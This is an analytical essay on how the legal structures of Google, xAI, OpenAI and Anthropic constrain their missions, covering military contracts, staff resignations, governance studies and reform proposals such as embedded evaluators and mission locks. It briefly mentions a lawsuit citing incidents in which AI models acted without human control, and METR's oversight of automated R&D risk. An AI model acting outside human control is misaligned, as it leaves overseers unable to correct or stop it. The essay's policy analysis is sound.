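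In February 2026, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Internal review can therefore still stop a military project, even without a published pledge. But Google could judge the drone swarm in advance because it was a specific product with an obvious use. When Google supplies a general model for classified work, it may never learn of the uses a reviewer would object to.

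### Why staff had less influence than in 2018

Turner tried to change the contract before Google signed it. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract wording and ways to oversee military use, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never replied. In his longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. He learned from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. that it had signed, and Google never announced the deal internally. He resigned in June.

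Others left too. A Google director who resigned that month accused management of having lost its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, stopped work the day after the deal became public, took sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. The BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

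None of this is known to have changed the contract. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military and would continue to. Fortune (2026) suggested that protest had less effect than it had over Maven because Google could now point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had agreed to similar terms. Google could also point to the serious legal and business risks of refusing, which the treatment of Anthropic had just shown. The protest was also smaller, with about a seventh as many signatures as the Maven letter.

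Turner puts more weight on who didn't threaten to leave. He had lunch with Dean, whose departure he thought would be a disaster for Google, and hoped that Dean would threaten to resign. Dean had already signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner infers from the lack of binding limits in the contract that Dean made no such threat, but admits this is a guess. The inference is weak, since Google might have refused Dean as well. But the OpenAI staff revolt of 2023 supports his view that managers respond to people they can't do without. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together, whereas Google's protesters left one or a few at a time.

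In August Hassabis gave up his post as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. The change should not be credited to the protesters. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) lists the resignations over the Pentagon deal alongside a flagship model that was months late and the loss of top researchers to competitors, and Fortune (2026) also treats the fight over defence contracts as one of several strains. The staff's clearest win in 2026 was on gagging former employees, where, by Breese's account, Liguori helped force Google to reverse its position.

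Any objections from Alphabet's shareholders to the end of the pledge or to the contract had no visible effect. Shareholders could question management, vote on resolutions or sell their shares, but they had little legal basis for a challenge, because directors of an ordinary corporation do not breach their duties by accepting lawful and profitable work. Refusing the work would also have been lawful. Google had withdrawn from Maven even though its corporate form included no public purpose.

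### xAI's 14 months as a benefit corporation

Musk set up xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a company with a stated public purpose. Sacra, an investment research firm, dates the incorporation to March 2023 in *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status*. Peterson made it public later that year in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, an exclusive for The Information.

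xAI's stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required an outside assessment of its progress and a public report every year, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. That is stricter than Delaware's law, which leaves measurement to the board. But the purpose did not mention AI, and almost any successful company could claim to have met it.

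By May 9, 2024, xAI had removed the public benefit language, according to Nevada records cited by Sacra. xAI made no announcement that drew attention, and the change came to light through those records. Almost a year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI and Anthropic as AI companies that had chosen the public benefit form. Because xAI held the status only briefly, it is unlikely to have owed the public more than one annual report.

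Sacra says the change removed one of the few formal legal checks on a company built for speed. That check was probably weak, because xAI's purpose was so broad and Musk controlled the company. It is hard to think of a decision that the benefit status would have prevented. The secrecy is more revealing, because about three months later Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose.

When xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, it no longer had a legally binding mission. Musk had said at the launch that xAI's goal was to understand the universe, but that was a slogan with no more legal force than Google's "Don't Be Evil". The War Department's list of classified suppliers includes SpaceX but not xAI.

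### Who had to agree to each change

The table compares what Google and xAI did with the steps OpenAI and Anthropic would have to take to remove their missions from their legal documents.

| Change | Whose consent | Who must hear of it | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops its weapons pledge (2025) | Google's own management | Nobody | Probably nobody |
| Google signs the classified contract (2026) | Google and the Pentagon | Nobody outside | Perhaps a party to the 2014 DeepMind sale, if its military clause still applied |
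| xAI ends its benefit status (2024) | Its board and stockholders, under Musk's control | Nevada, through a filing | At most its investors or directors |
| OpenAI Group changes its mission | The OpenAI Foundation, in writing | California's attorney general, 21 days ahead | The attorneys general |
| Anthropic gives up its PBC status | Its board, then its stockholders | Investors and the public, through securities filings | Stockholders with at least $2 million in shares |

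A state could have tried to sue Google under the kind of consumer protection law that California has used against OpenAI. Such laws punish companies for misleading the public, but a company that changes a policy and then follows the new one has not obviously misled anyone. Google would have faced more legal risk if it had left the pledge on its website and signed the contract anyway, so the law gave it a reason to delete the pledge and none to keep it.

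### Whether OpenAI or Anthropic could have done the same

Legal form explains very little about how these companies handle military work. Anthropic and OpenAI could drop a limit on military use about as easily as Google did. Anthropic's managers could have rewritten its two bans, and although a charity controls OpenAI, it agreed to military use for "all lawful purposes" two months before Google did. Of Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, only Anthropic refused, and its certificate of incorporation did not require it to.

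Neither company could now do what xAI did. The OpenAI Foundation's directors might readily agree to a change, since most of them also sit on the company's board, but they would have to notify California first, so the change would not go unnoticed.

Anthropic's protection is weaker and more recent. Its board would have to propose the change, and the three directors whom the trust alone elects would probably resist. The founders' 50.1% of the vote would probably be enough to pass it, unless the certificate requires a larger majority. As a listed company, Anthropic would have to explain the proposal publicly to its stockholders before they voted, a duty it did not have before November 2026.

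## Studies comparing the companies and proposals for enforcement

Scholars who compare the companies' structures mostly doubt that the structures work, but they disagree about why. Some think the people who guard a mission are too weak to resist financial pressure. Two Harvard researchers argue that such people can also be too powerful and damage the mission they are supposed to protect. These explanations suggest different remedies.

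### The AI Now study

Maroussia Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, wrote *Public Good or Private Gain?* for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI in the public interest. Lévesque compared the legal forms of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies did. OpenAI can also be compared with itself over time because it has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation (PBC). If legal form mattered much, the companies' conduct should differ, and OpenAI's should have changed with its structure.

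Lévesque found that the companies all come to follow their financial interest, and attributed this to their need for capital. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the missions further, although listings also give activist shareholders and securities law a larger role.

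In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of the study, Lévesque (2026) wrote that "corporate structure alone does not force" companies to live up to their missions. The Pentagon dispute supports this, since nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation required it to refuse the government's terms. The study's stronger claim is that the companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". Anthropic's refusal contradicts this, because the company risked billions of dollars in revenue to keep two limits on the use of Claude. Refusing may have turned out to be good for business, but Anthropic could not have known that in February. If every sacrifice that later proves profitable counts as self-interest, almost nothing could disprove the claim.

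The result also depends on which practices a study compares. All three companies raise or spend enormous sums, so they look similar in how they pursue capital and customers, but less so in their military contracts or the models they hold back. In a fair test, researchers would choose the practices before looking at the outcomes and would include decisions that cost a company revenue, such as Anthropic's two-month delay in the general release of a Mythos-class model.

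The study also cannot show what a mission adds, because all three companies say they exist to benefit humanity. It can compare legal forms, since Google's parent has an ordinary corporate one, but DeepMind still has a mission statement. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a digital rights group, included Meta and xAI in a study of how market strategy and corporate structure affect companies' decisions. That is a better range of cases, but the five companies also differ in their founders, customers and sources of money, so comparing them still cannot isolate the effect of a mission. Google also does not fit well with the explanation based on capital, because it dropped its weapons pledge even though it could pay for AI out of its advertising profits.

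Safety ratings suggest that the companies have not fully converged. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas, with OpenAI first in risk assessment. This is weak evidence that structure made the difference, because the index also grades governance, so an unusual structure can raise a company's score even if it doesn't change what the company does. Google DeepMind also ranked in the top three, although its parent has an ordinary corporate structure.

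### How amoral drift works

Lévesque's explanation resembles an older theory by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In a 2017 paper, they defined amoral drift as the tendency of public companies to lose their social commitments over time, because boards fear takeovers and misunderstand their legal duties. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains how this drift happens.

If a "clean" company avoids a profitable but harmful activity, a bidder who plans to start that activity can offer shareholders more than the current share price. Each shareholder compares the extra money with the harm, but counts the harm only as far as they feel responsible for it. For example, a shareholder might gain $2,000 by selling, but be willing to give up $50,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were theirs alone. If the chance that their shares decide the outcome is one in 100,000, the harm counts for only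 50 cents in their decision. They sell, and so does nearly everyone else, even if most would have preferred the company to stay clean.

The board anticipates the takeover bid, so it starts the harmful activity itself to keep the share price high and deter the bidder. Hart and Zingales thought the board would do this even without a bidder, because directors believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value.

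They suggested that founders could protect a company by writing its purpose into its certificate, giving some shares extra votes, or creating a board like a charitable foundation's. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have used all three, which makes a hostile bid much less of a threat.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter nonetheless predicted in 2025 that both companies would drift from their missions under pressure from their own staff and technology partners. It recommends that companies concerned about their missions consider everyone they pay in equity. Gad Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* similarly criticises structures that give formal control to independent "alignment champions", because a big partner or an irreplaceable founder still has informal leverage.

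OpenAI's staff revolt of 2023 fits this argument well, but events in 2026 fit it less well. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their companies to be more cautious, even though delays could reduce the value of their shares. Equity gives staff a reason to favour growth, but some evidently care more about the danger. Whether staff protect or erode a mission probably depends on whom the company hires and what they think is at stake.

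### Ben & Jerry's and the removal of mission guardians

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) study companies that take money from investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. They call these guardians "agents without principals" because the guardians answer to nobody. They warn that guardians may do too much, whereas critics usually expect them to do too little.

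They found only three companies with such a sharp conflict built in: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the company an eleven-member board. Nine of the directors would choose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could ask for one of them to be removed. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations, while the board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand.

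For two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disputes private. By the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected. In July 2021 the board decided, against Unilever's wishes, to stop sales of Ben & Jerry's in the occupied West Bank, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licence. Several US states sold Unilever securities. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*), though other factors may have contributed.

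In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee of Ben & Jerry's what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, including in the West Bank. The Ben & Jerry's directors, who had tried to end sales there, had hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble". They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where most of the directors lost their seats after dismissing Sam Altman.

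Fried and Reiter put much of the blame on investors' inability to remove the guardians at either company. Anthropic's trustees are different because a large enough majority of stockholders can end the trust. Fried told Gioino that this "kill switch" makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will back off before a conflict escalates. The researchers admit that trustees who back off may fail to protect the public. They also predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove.

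The warning is useful, but it is based on two failures, and OpenAI's is the weaker example. Its investors faced a serious risk but did not lose their money. The directors also seem to have acted mainly because they distrusted Altman, so the outcome does not show what happens when guardians try to stop a dangerous model. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

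The guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI lost even though investors could not remove them. Unilever controlled the Ben & Jerry's business, and Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff new jobs. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames the Ben & Jerry's failure on a parent company that faced no checks and had different motives from its subsidiary. This implies that guardians need more protection from owners, whereas Fried and Reiter think it is investors who need more protection from guardians. The public record at Ben & Jerry's supports both views, because the board stretched its mandate and Unilever then bypassed the board.

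Zvi Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic's founders and staff can now use the kill switch together. If he is right, the trustees have to worry less about outside investors and more about the founders and staff they are supposed to check.

### Wider standing to sue

One proposal is to let more people enforce a mission in court. A state could give standing to recognised public interest groups, or to people materially affected by a PBC's conduct. Enforcement would then depend less on whether an attorney general or a large stockholder wanted to act.

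Some groups have already sued on grounds that do not depend on the companies' missions. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12 in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). California's attorney general used the same state law against OpenAI four days later. The nonprofits cite the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which models acted without human control. They want to halt further development, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026). Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property.

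Opponents of wider standing usually object that companies would face endless lawsuits, some of them from competitors. A court could limit this by screening cases early, as California's attorney general does in deciding whether a private person may sue over a charity. But allowing more plaintiffs would achieve little if judges continued to defer to directors. The stockholders in *Drakes Landing* had standing and still lost. For suits over missions to succeed, a legislature would also have to define what directors must do, because "benefit humanity" gives a judge very little to apply.

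### Separate boards and staff

Critics of OpenAI want the body that oversees the mission to have its own directors, investigators and budget. Its members could then question a release without being responsible for its revenue, and they would not have to rely on management for information. OpenAI would need to add Foundation directors who do not serve on the PBC's board and hire staff for the Safety and Security Committee.

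The best objection is that directors cut off from the business can misjudge it, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Fried told Gioino that even when nothing goes wrong, having to persuade another group of people can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving company.

This objection applies much less to staff than to directors. Investigators who report to the committee would not slow a release unless they found a problem, and they would help part-time directors avoid such misjudgements. Of the proposals to change how the companies govern themselves, this is probably the cheapest, and OpenAI could carry it out without a new law.

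### Audited benefit reports

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020), in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, concluded that apart from having to state a social purpose, a public benefit corporation differs little from an ordinary one. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* goes further, calling AI companies' use of the form "ethics-washing". Delaware lets a public benefit corporation's board choose the standards by which it reports on its public benefit. A law could instead require common standards and an independent auditor. An audit would at least make it harder for a company to publish only its successes.

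Auditors work best when they can check a number against a record. They could confirm how many software flaws Claude found or how much money the OpenAI Foundation gave away, but they have no accepted way to measure whether a model benefited humanity. A company could pass every audit while making the wrong decision about its most dangerous model. Audits would be more useful if they covered specific decisions, for example by checking how often the safety committee asked for a delay and whether management complied.

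Stock market listings provide a partial substitute, because investors can sue over false statements in a company's filings. Lévesque counts securities law among campaigners' tools. But a company can avoid such a suit by telling investors that it will put growth first.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Outside groups had tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But pre-release testing cannot reveal much about models a company never plans to release.

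Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

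| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | They publish independently, but OpenAI may ask for a delay |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information |

Anthropic's right to redact has so far mattered more than the absence of a veto, which led headlines such as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators reported that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could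 help other developers move faster. That could be a reasonable safety precaution or a way to protect a commercial lead, and readers cannot judge which without seeing the evidence.

METR has some protection against misleading redactions. It is allowed to disclose that Anthropic removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

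That disagreement is better evidence of METR's independence than any rule about share ownership. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside a bank, but unlike them, METR has no regulator's powers behind it and cannot stop a release or punish a company for ignoring its advice. If not too much is redacted, its reports can give directors, trustees and attorneys general information they would otherwise get only from management.

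### A mission lock in law

A mission lock prevents a company from changing its purpose without the consent of someone outside its management. A statute could require approval from a court or an attorney general, or a company could give a charity special shares with a veto over the change. Democracy Collaborative's *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?* proposed "mission shares" with extra votes for OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares now provide part of a mission lock, because OpenAI's PBC needs the Foundation's consent to change its mission.

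A company can remain a public benefit corporation (PBC) for years if its leaders want it to. Roosevelt Forward's *Beyond Statements* cites the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, which became a PBC in 2015 and has remained one through changes of leadership. xAI gave up a similar status after 14 months. A provision locking in the status would have prevented that, but xAI's purpose was so broad that keeping the status would have made little difference.

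A lock also protects only the document that contains it. Anthropic's promise to pause was in a policy, so a lock on its certificate would not have saved the promise. Locking safety policies too would make it harder for companies to correct thresholds that turn out to be badly designed. A legislature could instead let companies tighten a commitment freely but require outside approval to loosen it. Even then, the protection would depend on how firmly officials enforced it. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock market listing, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement.

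### Seats for staff or the public

In *Taming the Corporate Leviathan*, Bennett and Claassen consider who should decide what a company's purpose requires. They call for a "proper politicisation" of corporate purpose and more radical changes to institutions. One way would be to give staff or members of the public seats on the board. Germany already gives workers up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards. Public representatives would also address Fried and Reiter's complaint about guardians without principals, because someone outside the board could choose and replace them.

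The difficulty is deciding who chooses the directors. Bennett and Claassen acknowledge that political control can bring corruption and inefficiency. In the current Pentagon dispute, for example, if the federal government had appointed some of Anthropic's directors, it could have pressed from inside the boardroom for the military uses that the company refused. A randomly selected citizens' panel would be harder for a government to control, but its members would need a lot of technical help.

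Staff would know the technology much better and could warn directors early, which might have helped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. But they also own shares, and they sided with the chief executive in OpenAI's 2023 crisis. A staff seat would be more useful for informing the board than for casting a vote on behalf of humanity.

### Regulation instead of corporate purpose

Some critics think governments should regulate AI directly instead of relying on corporate missions. De Brún and Satija make this case in *Big Tech's Big Lie*, which calls PBC status a "mirage of altruism" that helps companies avoid regulation. A law can apply to Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as to companies with a mission, and it can set a definite rule with a penalty.

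Regulation also deals with competition, which none of the internal reforms can do. Fried and Reiter point out that if one or two companies give up a profitable but dangerous opportunity, the others will take it. De Brún and Satija's suspicion about motives applies less well today, since Dario Amodei now wants a law that could block dangerous training runs at every company, including Anthropic. A company can still ask for regulation in general while resisting the rules that would hurt it most, so its lobbying on particular bills is better evidence of what it wants.

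The main objection to regulation is that governments are slow and know less than the companies. California's SB 53, for example, makes companies follow safety frameworks that they largely write themselves. Hart and Zingales gave a more general reason why regulation cannot do everything. Some harms are much cheaper to avoid than to repair, as when a company chooses not to burn coal instead of cleaning the air afterwards. No regulator can foresee every such choice.

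Regulation is the best remedy for dangers that officials can already describe, especially when a careful company would lose business to a careless one. It is less suited to a new danger that only a company's own researchers have noticed. The public then still depends on those researchers being able to reach someone who has the authority to stop the work and is willing to use it.
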